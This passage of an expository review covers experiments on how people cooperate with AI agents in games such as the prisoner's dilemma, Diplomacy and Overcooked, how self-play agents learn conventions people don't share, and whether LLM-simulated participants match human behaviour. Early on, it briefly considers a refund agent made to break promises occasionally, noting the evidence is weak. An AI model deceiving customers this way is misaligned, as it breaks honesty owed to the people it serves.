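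These guesses predicted people's cooperation better than any other survey answer. On this view, people feel more obliged to cooperate with a partner who would stop cooperating if others did than with one who cooperates regardless. That fits Karpus and colleagues' experiments, in which people felt less guilty about exploiting machines than about exploiting humans. But participants made these guesses after ten rounds of play, and someone who has just cooperated may assume that others did too. Testing the explanation would require changing participants' beliefs before the game and checking whether their choices changed.

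The role of broken promises is even less certain. Across the three personas, human cooperation was highest with agents that occasionally broke a promise, with a peak at about 18% of promises broken, based on the published coefficients. However, most agents that never broke a promise had the cooperative persona, and most that sometimes did had the fair one. The personas also wrote different messages, so this pattern can't isolate the effect of breaking promises, and the paper describes its findings as correlational. A developer who made the refund agent lie occasionally would be relying on the least tested part of the result.

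Wang, Song and colleagues also ran a version in which participants knew only that their partners were "intelligent machines or humans", and the main results were the same. Participants who cooperated little with cooperative agents were therefore probably reacting more to the agents' behavior than to the machine label, although some may have guessed from the messages whether their partner was a machine.

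An AI-only experiment would have ranked the agents differently. Two cooperative agents would almost always cooperate, while two fair ones would sometimes defect, so the developer would choose the cooperative persona. Wang, Song and colleagues ran simulations with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the personas produced similar behaviour in each model. This suggests that other models can play a fair agent, but doesn't show that people would respond to them the same way. Most participants were Chinese university students, and reactions to machines can vary greatly between countries, as the previous section showed.

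### Predicting the partner's next move

A change to an agent may work well in simulations but have a smaller effect with people. Elif Akata and colleagues tested one such change in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, asking GPT-4 to predict its partner's next move before choosing its own.

The first experiments had no human players. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 kept defecting after the other player defected once, but it did so less when the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes.

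The second game was the battle of the sexes, in which two players earn something only if they choose the same option. One option pays 10 to the first player and 7 to the second, and the other option reverses these amounts. People often take turns between the two. GPT-4 kept choosing the option it earned more from, so when its partner alternated, their choices matched in only half the rounds. When asked, GPT-4 correctly predicted its partner's alternation from round five, but it did not use the prediction when making its own choices.

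The experimenters then had GPT-4 make the prediction before choosing. It began to alternate in round five and matched the scripted partner in 80% of rounds, up from 50%.

Next, 195 people played ten rounds of each game, half of them with the ordinary GPT-4 and half with the version that predicted first. In the battle of the sexes, predicting first increased coordination and participants' scores. A rough conversion of the reported effects gives a coordination gain of 8 or 9 percentage points, compared with 30 points against the script. The script alternated perfectly from the start, which real people don't always do. In the prisoner's dilemma, joint cooperation rose slightly, but participants' scores didn't change noticeably.

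Participants didn't know whether their partner was a person or a machine, and they were more likely to think it was a person when GPT-4 predicted first. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from people treating the agent as human. The experiment also had no pairs of people, so we can't know from it whether people did as well with either version as they would with each other. But it shows that changing how an agent anticipates its partner's behavior can affect how people play with it. Current reasoning models may make such predictions without being asked, so a developer would have to measure the effect again.

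### One bot among three people

In a group, people may not be able to tell what the machine did. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, by Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, tested this with a public goods game in which three people and one scripted bot played ten rounds. Each player had 100 tokens per round, and each token contributed returned 0.375 tokens to every member. The instructions described the bot as either a human or an AI. The bot always contributed everything, always contributed nothing, or matched the group's previous average. Participants saw only the group's total.

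The August 2026 version of the paper reports data from 236 participants. Their contributions started at 40 to 50 tokens and fell to between 30 and 40, as often happens in this game. On average, participants contributed 0.4 tokens less with the AI label than with the human label, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 less to 2.95 more. The label also had no detectable effect on what participants thought others expected of them, or on whether they cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma afterwards.

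The bot's behaviour made no clear difference either. Groups with a bot that gave everything contributed about as much as groups with a bot that gave nothing. Mutzner and colleagues attribute this to the feedback, because participants could not trace a change in the total to the bot, which was only one of four contributors. Their estimates suggest that participants gave about 0.14 tokens more for each extra token that the others had contributed on average in the previous round. Replacing a bot that gives nothing with one that gives 100 tokens raises the average contribution of a participant's three partners by about 33 tokens, so the participant would directly add only about five.

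If people barely respond to whether the fourth player gives everything or nothing, it's not surprising that they don't respond to its label. Mutzner and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against assuming the same result when people can see what the AI contributes. They also list as limits that the interactions were short and anonymous, that the bot could not adapt, and that 18.6% of participants doubted the description of their group, though excluding them did not change the main result. People were also in the majority. Mutzner and colleagues cite an experiment by Kinga Makovi and colleagues that found a machine penalty when participants believed that all their partners were machines.

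The equivalence is less certain than it sounds, for two statistical reasons. The team chose the five-token margin after registering the experiment. The model also allows for differences between participants but not between groups, and because members of a group influence one another, the reported interval is probably too narrow. Even so, a large label effect seems unlikely under these conditions, which resemble those of an online community or a shared budget.

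### Choosing a partner

People can also respond to an agent by choosing a different partner. In *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 675 participants. They adapted the trust game so that the first mover, the selector, could keep 10 points or invest them in one of two candidates, and the chosen candidate could return up to 30. Before deciding, the selector could ask both candidates a question and read their answers. Partners changed every round, so selectors could learn about candidates in general but not build a relationship with any one of them.

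In the mixed groups, half the candidates were GPT-4o bots. In the first experiment, the bots returned 19.1 points on average, compared with 11.4 for human candidates. Their messages were also about two and a half times as long as the humans', so they were easy to spot in principle. A selector who always chose the candidate with the longer message would have picked the more profitable one about 76% of the time.

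*Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (2025), a longer paper by the same team, reports how often selectors chose each kind of candidate. In rounds where selectors chose no candidate, they kept their points.

| | Chose a bot | Chose a person |
|---|---|---|
| Identity hidden, first experiment | 41% | 45% |
| Identity shown, first two rounds | 36% | 53% |
| Identity shown, last five rounds | 54% | 39% |

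When candidates' identities were hidden, selectors expected 13.7 points from bots and 12.8 from people, although bots returned far more. They had attributed some of the bots' generosity to the human candidates and some of the humans' selfishness to the bots. By the last round, selectors expected human candidates to return about four points more than those candidates actually returned.

Showing which candidates were bots made selectors less likely to choose them at first and more likely to later. In the first two rounds, selectors expected at least as much from bots as from people, so low expectations do not explain their initial reluctance. The labels then let them learn about each group separately, and by the final round they expected 18.2 points from bots and 13.4 from people.

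Competition from generous bots did not make the human candidates more generous. When identity was visible, they returned less as the game went on, which made up for being chosen less often. No candidate could gain much by improving the reputation of people in general, because selectors couldn't recognise individuals from one round to the next. A marketplace with personal ratings might produce a different result.

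The longer paper adds a third experiment, with 300 participants and 18 rounds. When the labels were visible, selectors again moved towards the bots. When the labels were hidden, selectors also chose bots more often than they chose people in the second half (50% against 41%), but they increasingly kept their points. The selectors with the least accurate beliefs were the most likely to stop investing. Concealing that an agent is an AI may therefore avoid an early penalty but reduce cooperation later.

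### When identity matters less

Other evidence is less encouraging about whether people can overcome an initial distrust of machines. In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues used an algorithm that was better than people at getting human partners to cooperate, but only when it posed as a person. They hoped that people who knew it was a bot would come to recognise its skill, but senior author Talal Rahwan told Scientific American that "we failed at this goal."

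The difference may come from what people could learn in each game. Jiang and colleagues showed selectors what both candidates would have returned, including the one they didn't choose, so even selectors who avoided bots saw how generous the bots were. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, someone who distrusts a reciprocating agent and defects will probably make it defect too, which then seems to justify the distrust. This explanation would account for both results, but no one has tested it by giving people in a prisoner's dilemma the same extra information.

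The games also differ in whether people can exploit a generous machine. A selector can benefit from a bot's generosity only by investing in it, whereas a person in a prisoner's dilemma earns more by defecting against a generous agent. This would explain why overly generous bots eventually attracted partners while Wang, Song and colleagues' cooperative agents drew less cooperation than fair ones. The refund dispute is closer to the prisoner's dilemma, since a customer gains by exaggerating the damage when the agent accepts every claim.

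Whether a partner is an AI or a person can also affect how strongly people react to its bad behaviour. Tan, Li and Wu (2025), in *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, had adults play a repeated trust game with an AI or a person. Participants trusted both equally at the start. Over time they invested more in the AI, were more willing to invest again after a loss, and learned more slowly from its poor returns. The students who kept cooperating after a partner they knew was a computer defected were similarly tolerant. A shop might welcome this patience, but customers could be slow to notice when an agent treats them badly.

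The experiments suggest that the machine label has less effect under two conditions. People rely on it less once they have informative experience of the agent's behaviour, as selectors did after several rounds with visible labels. The label also has little effect when people can't trace any behaviour to the machine, as in the group with anonymous totals. People can reward the agent for good behaviour or punish it for bad only in the first case, so an agent that goes unnoticed in a group avoids the penalty for being labelled a machine but doesn't earn trust.

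The refund agent deals with one customer at a time and will probably have to disclose that it is an AI, so the developer can't count on anonymity. Experience with the agent could help, but many customers will have only one dispute, and they won't see how it treated others. For them, the reaction to the AI label may matter as much as in the one-shot games of the previous section.

Most of these experiments also held the agent fixed while people learned. The bots in the partner-selection games had no memory of earlier rounds, and those in the public goods game followed a script. Jiang and colleagues call for research on agents that adapt to people, for example by signalling that they are machines so that selectors don't confuse them with less trustworthy humans. A shop's agent would also adapt if the developer retrained it on past disputes. If enough customers exploited a generous agent, retraining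 could make it stricter, and honest customers might then cooperate less.

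## Conventions and norms that differ between AI agents and people

A developer can also use practice disputes between two copies of the refund agent as training, reinforcing the moves that led to good outcomes over many thousands of disputes. This method, called self-play, has produced programs that beat the best human players at chess and Go. It is much less reliable when the agent has to cooperate with people, because two copies can settle on a convention (one of several workable patterns of joint behaviour) that people don't use.

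### Why self-play works for chess

Chess is a two-player zero-sum game, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. In such a game, a minimax strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. If the game favours neither side, a player who follows the strategy can't lose on average. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that sound self-play methods converge to such a strategy without human data.

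When a two-player zero-sum game has several equilibria, it doesn't matter which one self-play finds. Any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other, and every such pairing gives the same average result. If the agent's human opponent makes mistakes, they only help the agent. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, illustrate this with two tiny games in which the agent moves first and a person second. In the competitive game, the agent picks the branch that earns it 3 points if the person replies well, but the person makes a mistake and the agent gets 7.

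In the cooperative game, both players receive the same reward. The agent tries for an outcome worth 8 points, which also requires the right move from the person. The person again makes the wrong move, and both get 1 point, the worst result in the game. A refund dispute has only two players, but it isn't zero-sum, since both do better if both are honest. The developer therefore can't use the minimax guarantee to predict how well the agent will do with customers.

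### Two equally good conventions

Suppose two players meet in a narrow corridor, and each steps to their own left or right. They pass if they choose the same side and collide if they don't.

| | Partner goes left | Partner goes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player goes left** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **Player goes right** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

Both agents going left and both going right are equilibria, and self-play reaches one or the other by chance. The first moves are random, and one side will happen to bring slightly more reward. Each copy then chooses that side more often, which further increases the other copy's reward for choosing it. One training run might end with agent A, which always goes left, and another with agent B, which always goes right.

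Now suppose that people in this building go left 90% of the time. The table shows the average score per player for each pairing.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| **Agent B** | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| **Person** | 9 | 1 | 8.2 |

Both agents score perfectly in self-play. With people, A does slightly better than people do with each other, and B nearly always collides. A developer who tested each agent only with copies of itself could not tell the two apart. Because A and B score zero together, the developer could learn from pairing them that there is more than one convention, but not which one people follow.

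The repeated prisoner's dilemma has the same problem, because permanent defection and grim trigger can both be equilibria. More computing power for self-play doesn't solve it, because each outcome is stable once the copies reach it.

### Overcooked

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues looked for this effect in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup earns both players 20 points. The study used five kitchens, some so cramped that the cooks easily got in each other's way.

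The experimenters trained one kind of agent in self-play and another in a small population of agents that trained with one another. For a third kind, they recorded pairs of people playing, trained a model to imitate them, and then trained the agent to work with that model. They used a second imitation model, built from recordings they had kept separate, as a test partner.

The first two kinds of agent scored very well when paired with themselves and far worse with the simulated human. They often struggled to match an agent that merely imitated people. The simulated human's weaker play accounts for only part of the drop, since an agent trained directly with that partner did much better. The agent trained with the first human model scored in between.

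Sixty people then played online, each with one kind of agent. The agent trained with a human model did better than the other two in three of the five kitchens, and about as well as the better of those two in the rest. Its average advantage over the self-play agent was statistically significant (p = 0.01), though smaller than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspect that real people learned the agents' habits, which the simulated human couldn't do. In one ring-shaped kitchen, for example, the self-play agents usually stuck to one direction and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

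The statistical significance of the result against the self-play agent also depends on which games are counted. The main analysis excluded 41 games that were incomplete or in which the participant wasn't really trying. With those games included, the advantage just missed significance (p = 0.06). Many of the excluded participants had spent the game watching the agent or blocking its path, perhaps to find out where it would break, since they knew it was an AI. Excluding them makes sense for measuring coordination, but a shop that used an AI agent would still have to serve customers who behaved this way.

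Overcooked is a common-interest game, not a social dilemma. Both players receive every reward, so neither can gain at the other's expense. The poor scores show that two willing partners can fail because each expects something different, and this finding also applies to social dilemmas. The experiment can't show how often people would exploit the agent if they could profit from it.

In a dilemma, the two problems can make each other worse, because a player may mistake an unfamiliar convention for bad faith. Two copies of the refund agent could learn to open with an extreme claim and then move quickly towards the middle. Each copy would discount the other's first claim. A customer who sees the same opening claim may think it is a lie and lie in return.

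### Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy is closer to a social dilemma. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and the first to control 18 wins. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can support another player's attack or defence. Players can hardly win without such help, but any ally may turn on them later. In the "no-press" version, players can't send messages, so they have to signal through their moves.

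In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a program called DipNet to imitate human players, using a collection of more than 150,000 games. They then trained a copy further in self-play and compared how the two versions supported other players in games where one version played every seat.

| | Share of support orders that went to another player | Share of those that made the difference |
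|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 7.4% | 10.2% |
| Imitation, then self-play | 9.1% | 5.3% |
| People, no messages | 14.7% | 7.7% |

A support order was decisive if the attack or defence would have failed without it. After self-play, DipNet supported other players more often, but that support was only about half as likely to be decisive. Multiplying the two shares shows that decisive support for another player fell from about 0.75% of all support orders to 0.48%. The self-play version was no weaker overall, so win rates alone would not have shown this decline in useful cooperation. One self-play agent among six imitators won 14.0% of games, while one imitator among six self-play agents won 6.2%.

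Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent, DORA, without any human data. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, DORA won about 87% of the points in 26 games against top human players. Theory predicts this result because the two-player version is zero-sum.

With seven players, an equal share of the points is 14.3%. A single DORA scored 11.0% against six copies of SearchBot, a program built on human games, while a single SearchBot scored only 1.1% against six DORAs. DORA had become very good at a way of playing that only its own copies used. It did badly even with versions of itself from other training runs. When one DORA played against six copies of a DORA trained separately, it scored 7.5% or 3.2%, depending on which of the two was outnumbered.

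These two DORAs are a real example of the problem that agents A and B face in the corridor. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that a support order must match the supported move exactly. Two allies who want to attack the same province must therefore agree on which one attacks and which one supports. Either arrangement works if everyone expects it, but an outsider who expects the other one is useless as an ally.

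The test first included people in 2022, in a 200-game tournament with 62 human players. Each game had six people and one of four agents, and each agent played 50 games. The people knew that one of the seven players was a bot, but not which one.

| Agent | Training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play held close to human play | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, held less closely | 26% |
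| BRBot | Against imitations of people | 23% |
| DORA | Self-play only | 13% |

DORA scored half as much as the best agent. In a ranking adjusted for opponents' strength, it came 32nd of 43, behind 28 of the 39 people who had played at least five games. The standard errors were 3 or 4 percentage points, so the tournament doesn't show which of the top three agents was best, and Bakhtin and colleagues say it doesn't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people. But the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is too large to be explained by chance.

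### Similar incentives, different strategies

In the prisoner's dilemma, researchers can see exactly which conventions agents learn. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, compared pairs of people with pairs of Q-learners in the same repeated games. The human data came from earlier experiments and, for games those hadn't covered, from 240 new participants in Germany. The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, with three values of R and four values of δ, the probability of another round. Each pair of Q-learners trained until neither had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, up to a limit of a billion rounds.

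Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2023) also ran the games with pairs of GPT-3.5 agents in an earlier version of *Algorithmic Cooperation*, telling each agent to maximise its total payoff. The table gives cooperation rates for five of the twelve games.

| δ | R | People | Q-learners | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 8% | 0% | 76% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 60% | 0.4% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 40 | 80% | 39% | 81% |
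| 0.9 | 48 | 89% | 66% | 82% |
| 0.95 | 48 | 88% | 60% | 81% |

People and Q-learners both cooperated more when the reward for cooperating was higher and when the game was more likely to continue. People cooperated more than these Q-learners in all twelve games, and significantly more in eight. The gap was largest at δ = 0.75 and R = 40. The Q-learners almost never cooperated there, although by the calculation in the opening section a player needs only about 27% confidence in the partner for cooperation to be worthwhile.

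More random exploration during training changed how Q-learners compared with people, but the direction of the change varied. At δ = 0.95, Q-learners that explored a lot cooperated slightly more than people when R was 40 or 48. At δ = 0.9 and R = 40, more exploration cut the Q-learners' cooperation from 39% to about 20%.

GPT-3.5 cooperated between 75% and 82% of the time in every game, including the one in the first row, where even grim trigger can't sustain cooperation because δ is below the minimum of (50 − 32)/(50 − 25) = 0.72. A tester who chose only δ = 0.9 and R = 40 would have found 81% cooperation for GPT-3.5 and 80% for people, and might have concluded that the model played like a person. GPT-3.5 is out of date, but the newer models in *CoopEval* also barely reacted to changes in δ.

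People and Q-learners differed even more in their strategies than in their cooperation rates. These are the estimated shares of each strategy for δ = 0.9 and R = 48, where both groups cooperated often.

| Strategy | People | Q-learners |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat and its variants | 69% | 8% |
| Grim trigger and its variants | 17% | 0% |
| Always cooperate | 8% | 11% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | under 5% | 15% |
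| Win-shift lose-shift | under 5% | 56% |

Win-shift lose-shift, the strategy the Q-learners learn most often, cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round. Two players using it therefore alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Kasberger and colleagues explain how this odd rule can arise. Two learners that always defect keep earning 25 each, but both may eventually try cooperating after a round of mutual defection. If they do so at about the same time, they earn 48 each, and both learn to cooperate after mutual defection.

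Kasberger and colleagues ran no games between people and Q-learners, but we can work out how these strategies would play against each other. Suppose a trained win-shift lose-shift agent opens with cooperation and meets a person who plays tit-for-tat.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | C | D | D | C | D | D | C |
| Person | C | C | D | D | C | D | D |

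After the first round, the agent and the person never cooperate in the same round again. Each cooperates in one round out of three, always when the other defects. When the same agent plays a copy of itself, both cooperate in half of all rounds. The person plays the most common human strategy, and the result doesn't depend on a dislike of machines or a wish to exploit the other player.

Win-stay lose-shift has a less obvious version of this fault. It cooperates steadily with a tit-for-tat player until one of them makes a mistake, and then the pair falls into the same three-round cycle. Two win-stay lose-shift players would return to cooperation two rounds after the mistake. An agent that recovers from mistakes when playing its own copy may therefore fail to recover with a human partner.

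These calculations hold the agent's strategy fixed, since it stops changing when training ends. An agent that kept learning might adapt to the person, but Q-learners need far more rounds than any customer would play.

The strategies also depend on who trains with whom. Kasberger and colleagues put ten Q-learners in a group and gave each a new partner after every supergame, as in human experiments. Win-shift lose-shift disappeared, and grim trigger became the main cooperative strategy. Cooperation stayed below 10% except at δ = 0.95 with R at 40 or 48. Win-shift lose-shift had emerged because the same two learners played only each other throughout training, which is also how a developer would normally train a pair of copies.

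### What counts as a fair offer

The ultimatum game has a social norm, meaning a convention that carries moral weight. Colin Camerer's *Behavioral Game Theory* (2003), which surveys decades of experiments, reports that people typically offer 40% to 50% of the money. Responders rarely reject such offers but reject offers below about 20% roughly half the time.

Language models don't all share this norm. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) had several older models answer as ultimatum responders in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies*. The largest model accepted and rejected offers roughly as people do, while the smaller ones took little account of the offer's size. Newer models may well have learned the human pattern, and some of the reasoning models that Li and Shirado tested always paid to punish a player who took points from someone else.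 But instructions can override such a norm. An agent that follows an instruction to maximise its own earnings should accept any positive offer.

Suppose a proposer has £10 to divide and learns by playing against an AI responder whose instruction leads it to accept any positive offer. The best offer in whole pounds is £1, which leaves the proposer with £9. The proposer then plays against people. In line with Camerer's summary, assume that half of them accept £1 and 95% accept £4.

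| Offer | Proposer's average earnings with the AI | Proposer's average earnings with people |
|---|---|---|
| £1 | £9.00 | £4.50 |
| £4 | £6.00 | £5.70 |

The £1 offer, which was best with the AI, now earns £1.20 less than the fairer £4 offer. The £4 offer remains better as long as more than three-quarters of people accept it, so the exact figure of 95% doesn't matter much. Responders lose even more from the lower offer, averaging 50p instead of £3.80.

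In an AI-only experiment, the £1 offer would look like a complete success because it would produce a deal every time. If the refund agent learned to make settlement offers this way, it might offer a customer £5 for a broken £50 kettle. A copy of the agent would accept the £5, but half the customers might refuse it and dispute the charge with their bank.

### Repairing the mismatch with human data

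If agents learn the wrong conventions, one remedy is to show them the right ones, which may not take much data. Carroll and colleagues had only 12 to 17 recorded human games for each kitchen in Overcooked, and they used about half of them to build a model of human play for agents to train with. The model was crude and sometimes got stuck walking into things, but agents trained with it were still better partners for real people. The benefit largely disappeared in the two kitchens where the model imitated people worst.

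How the agent uses the data matters too. The Diplomacy researchers tried giving an agent a human starting point by training it to imitate people before self-play. In games against a mixed population of bots, it scored 15%, hardly better than DORA's 13%. Its play had drifted away from human conventions during training. The two Diplodocus agents scored 28% and 29% in the same test because their training kept pulling them back. In simplified form, the method values a strategy π at

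expected score − λ × D(π, τ),

where τ is a model of how people play and D measures how far π departs from it. A large λ makes the agent imitate people, and a small one lets it pursue points. While planning, Diplodocus assumes that the other players have a range of values of λ, some of them high. It then chooses its own move with a low one. In other words, it expects fairly human behaviour from others and looks for a strong reply.

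BRBot, which trained only against imitations of people, did less well in those bot games (18%). Bakhtin and colleagues suggest this is because imitation models blunder more than people do, so an agent that trains against them learns to count on mistakes that real opponents won't make.

A similar method works in simulated traffic. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-Compatible Driving Partners through Data-Regularized Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained cars in self-play with a small penalty for departing from human driving, using only 30 minutes of human demonstrations. The cars reached their goals 93% of the time and collided 3% of the time. They also did better on indirect measures of coordination with human drivers, but no people drove alongside them. The result still needs to be tested with drivers who can react, because in Overcooked the gap between agents shrank once real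 people took part.

A language model starts with much more human data than any of these agents. Bakhtin and colleagues give language as the clearest example of a convention, because an agent that learned to communicate purely through self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English. The refund agent already writes English and was trained on text about refunds, haggling and apologies. The developer's risk is closer to the one in Diplomacy, where an agent that started with a good model of human play drifted away from it during self-play. If the developer trains the agent on practice disputes between copies, a sensible precaution would be to keep it close to its original behaviour or to records of real disputes.

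The shop probably has such records, but from disputes between customers and human clerks. The research data has the same limitation, since the Overcooked recordings came from people playing with people and the Diplomacy players didn't know which opponent was the bot. An agent can learn from such data when customers expect an apology or what they consider a fair offer, but not how the same customers behave once they know they are dealing with a machine. In the American trust game described earlier, people shared with a human partner more than twice as often as with an AI, and an agent trained only on games between people would not have predicted the difference.

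## Whether simulated people can replace human participants

Instead of recruiting customers, the developer could use simulated participants, which are language models prompted or trained to answer as human participants would. If they were accurate, the developer could run thousands of disputes in an afternoon at little cost. Simulated participants have predicted fairly well how people play with each other in some one-shot games. They do worse in repeated games, and most tests of them don't cover how people treat an AI.

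### How to build a simulated participant

The simplest way to simulate a person is to tell a model to act like one. In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among Large Language Model agents*, Han, Battu and colleagues (2024) told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to pretend to be a human in a laboratory experiment and then explained the rules. Researchers can also give the model a persona, with details about one person such as age, gender and education. To make a "digital twin", they go further and give the model a real person's interview transcripts or earlier survey answers.

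Another method fits the prompts to data. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, write candidate prompts, run them through a game that people have already played, and keep the mixture whose choices come closest to the human ones. They warn that a prompt can fit the data and still fail in another game. Suppose people who divide $20 with a stranger offer between $6 and $9. A prompt telling the model to pick a random offer in that range would reproduce the data but make no sense with only $5 to divide. A prompt telling the model to be self-interested but fair might fit the data equally well and still work with $5. Holding back some of the $20 offers as a test wouldn't reveal the difference, because both prompts would pass. Manning and Horton therefore use only prompts based on a theory of behaviour, and test them on a different game.

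Fine-tuning trains the model further on human choices. Marcel Binz and colleagues fine-tuned a model called Centaur on data from psychology experiments, then tested it on participants and experiments they had left out of the training. The simulated human in the Overcooked experiments was an earlier and much cruder model, also trained on human choices.

### What counts as a match

A simulation may get the average cooperation rate right but not how much people vary, or it may get that variation right but not the effect of changing the rules. Even if it gets all three right, it may not predict what a particular person will do or how people will play a new game.

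Researchers often check whether a simulation reproduces published experimental effects. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. A simulation that produces an effect almost every time will agree with most published findings. If simulated customers became more honest after the refund agent apologised, the developer would learn little about real customers.

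*HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether a simulation leads to the same conclusion about an effect as the human study and whether the effect is the same size. Ten models were run through 12 well-established studies, using four ways of describing the participant. Agreement with the human results was limited and inconsistent. The description made a large difference. Larger models and simple combinations of models did not reliably do better.

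Predicting how individuals will behave is harder still. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) notes that a digital twin can reproduce the average difference between two conditions without predicting who will respond more strongly than others in the same condition. The developer may not need individual predictions to estimate how many customers will exaggerate, but would need them to identify which customers will.

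### Success in one-shot games

*Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence in favour of using simulated participants in social dilemmas. Three small open-weight models played 121 one-shot games that more than 500 visitors to a Barcelona games festival had played in 2014. Each player got 10 points if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one cooperated, the defector got between 5 and 15 points and the cooperator between 0 and 10, depending on the game. Some of these games are prisoner's dilemmas, and in others cooperating is the better choice whatever the partner does. The models had no personas and played each game 20 times.

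| | Average cooperation | Correlation with people across games |
|---|---|---|
| People | 48.0% | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.2% | 0.89 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.8% | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 72.2% | 0.70 |
| Equilibrium play | 50.0% | 0.78 |

Llama predicted people's cooperation rates better than game theory did. It was typically off by about 18 percentage points, compared with 31 for equilibrium play (mean squared errors of 0.031 and 0.096). Part of that error is chance, since 20 plays give only a rough estimate of each rate.

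How closely Llama's play matched people's depended on how the experimenters obtained its answers. When they asked for a one-word choice, its play looked almost random. It resembled human play only after they had the model reason through the payoffs and used a second model to discard replies with logical mistakes. They could compare each version with the human results, so the final match is partly a result of choosing the method that fit best. New games would be a fairer test. Cera Palatsi and colleagues have preregistered an experiment with 320 of them, meaning they publicly recorded the plan before collecting the data. But people haven't played these games yet, so the paper shows that Llama can reproduce existing human results, not yet that it can predict new ones.

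Manning and Horton tested their predictions on people. They started with a game in which two players each request an amount from 11 to 20, and a player who requests exactly one less than the other gets a bonus. Someone who expects a request of 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on. Each request therefore suggests how many steps ahead the player has reasoned. Manning and Horton used fewer than 200 human requests to choose a mixture of GPT-4o prompts that differed in depth of reasoning.

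Months later, they defined 883,320 new games by varying the rules, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one each. On average, the fitted agents gave 1.54 times as much probability to people's actual choices as GPT-4o did without the prompts, and 1.38 times as much as equilibrium predictions did. Because the games were a random sample, these averages should hold across the whole collection.

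This is strong evidence that simulation can predict human choices in new games. But the improvement is relative, so if GPT-4o alone gave a choice a 10% chance, the fitted agents would give it about 15%. The test also covers only initial play, when people choose before seeing what their partner does, whereas a refund dispute usually involves several exchanges.

### Repeated games

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared nine open-weight models with people in a large repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the human experiment, 625 people each played with four neighbours on a grid, and another 604 played in a network where they had between 2 and 16 neighbours. The nine models cooperated at very different rates on the grid. The experimenters chose a version of Llama 4 for a detailed comparison because it matched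 the human results most closely overall.

| | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cooperation, grid | 36.8% | 29.1% |
| Standard deviation between players, grid | 17.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Average cooperation, uneven network | 40.5% | 31.4% |
| Standard deviation between players, uneven network | 15.8 points | 14.8 points |

In the Llama 4 simulation, cooperation fell early and then levelled off, as it did among people, and average cooperation rates were within ten percentage points of the human averages. But the simulated players on the grid varied less than people did. If cooperation rates are roughly bell-shaped, about two-thirds of people cooperated in 20% to 54% of rounds, while about two-thirds of simulated players cooperated in 22% to 36%. This could mislead a shop, for example, because it loses most to customers who nearly always exaggerate, and a simulation like this would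 include too few of them.

Llama 4's spread of individual cooperation rates was more realistic in the uneven network. But a simple baseline, in which every player cooperated at random with a probability equal to the average human rate, still matched the human distribution better. The comparison somewhat favours the baseline, because it is given the correct average.

Llama 4's reactions to other players were further from people's. On the grid, after a simulated player cooperated, its chance of cooperating again differed from a person's by an average of 39 percentage points across levels of cooperation by its neighbours. After a simulated player defected, it responded to its neighbours' cooperation in the opposite way from people. Replacing a fifth of the simulated players with random ones improved some measures but did not correct these reactions.

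A simulation can match people's average cooperation rate and still react to its partner in the wrong way. Suppose people cooperate 80% of the time after their partner cooperates and 20% of the time after their partner defects, close to the rates that Hilbe and colleagues measured. If x is the long-run cooperation rate of two such people, then x = 0.2 + 0.6x, so x is 50%. A simulation that ignores its partner and cooperates half the time has the same average. So does a simulation that reverses the human reactions, cooperating 20% of the time after cooperation and 80% after defection, when it plays a copy of itself, because x = 0.8 − 0.6x also gives 50%.

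| Player | With its own kind | With an agent that always cooperates | With an agent that always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Simulation that ignores its partner | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Simulation with reversed reactions | 50% | 20% | 80% |

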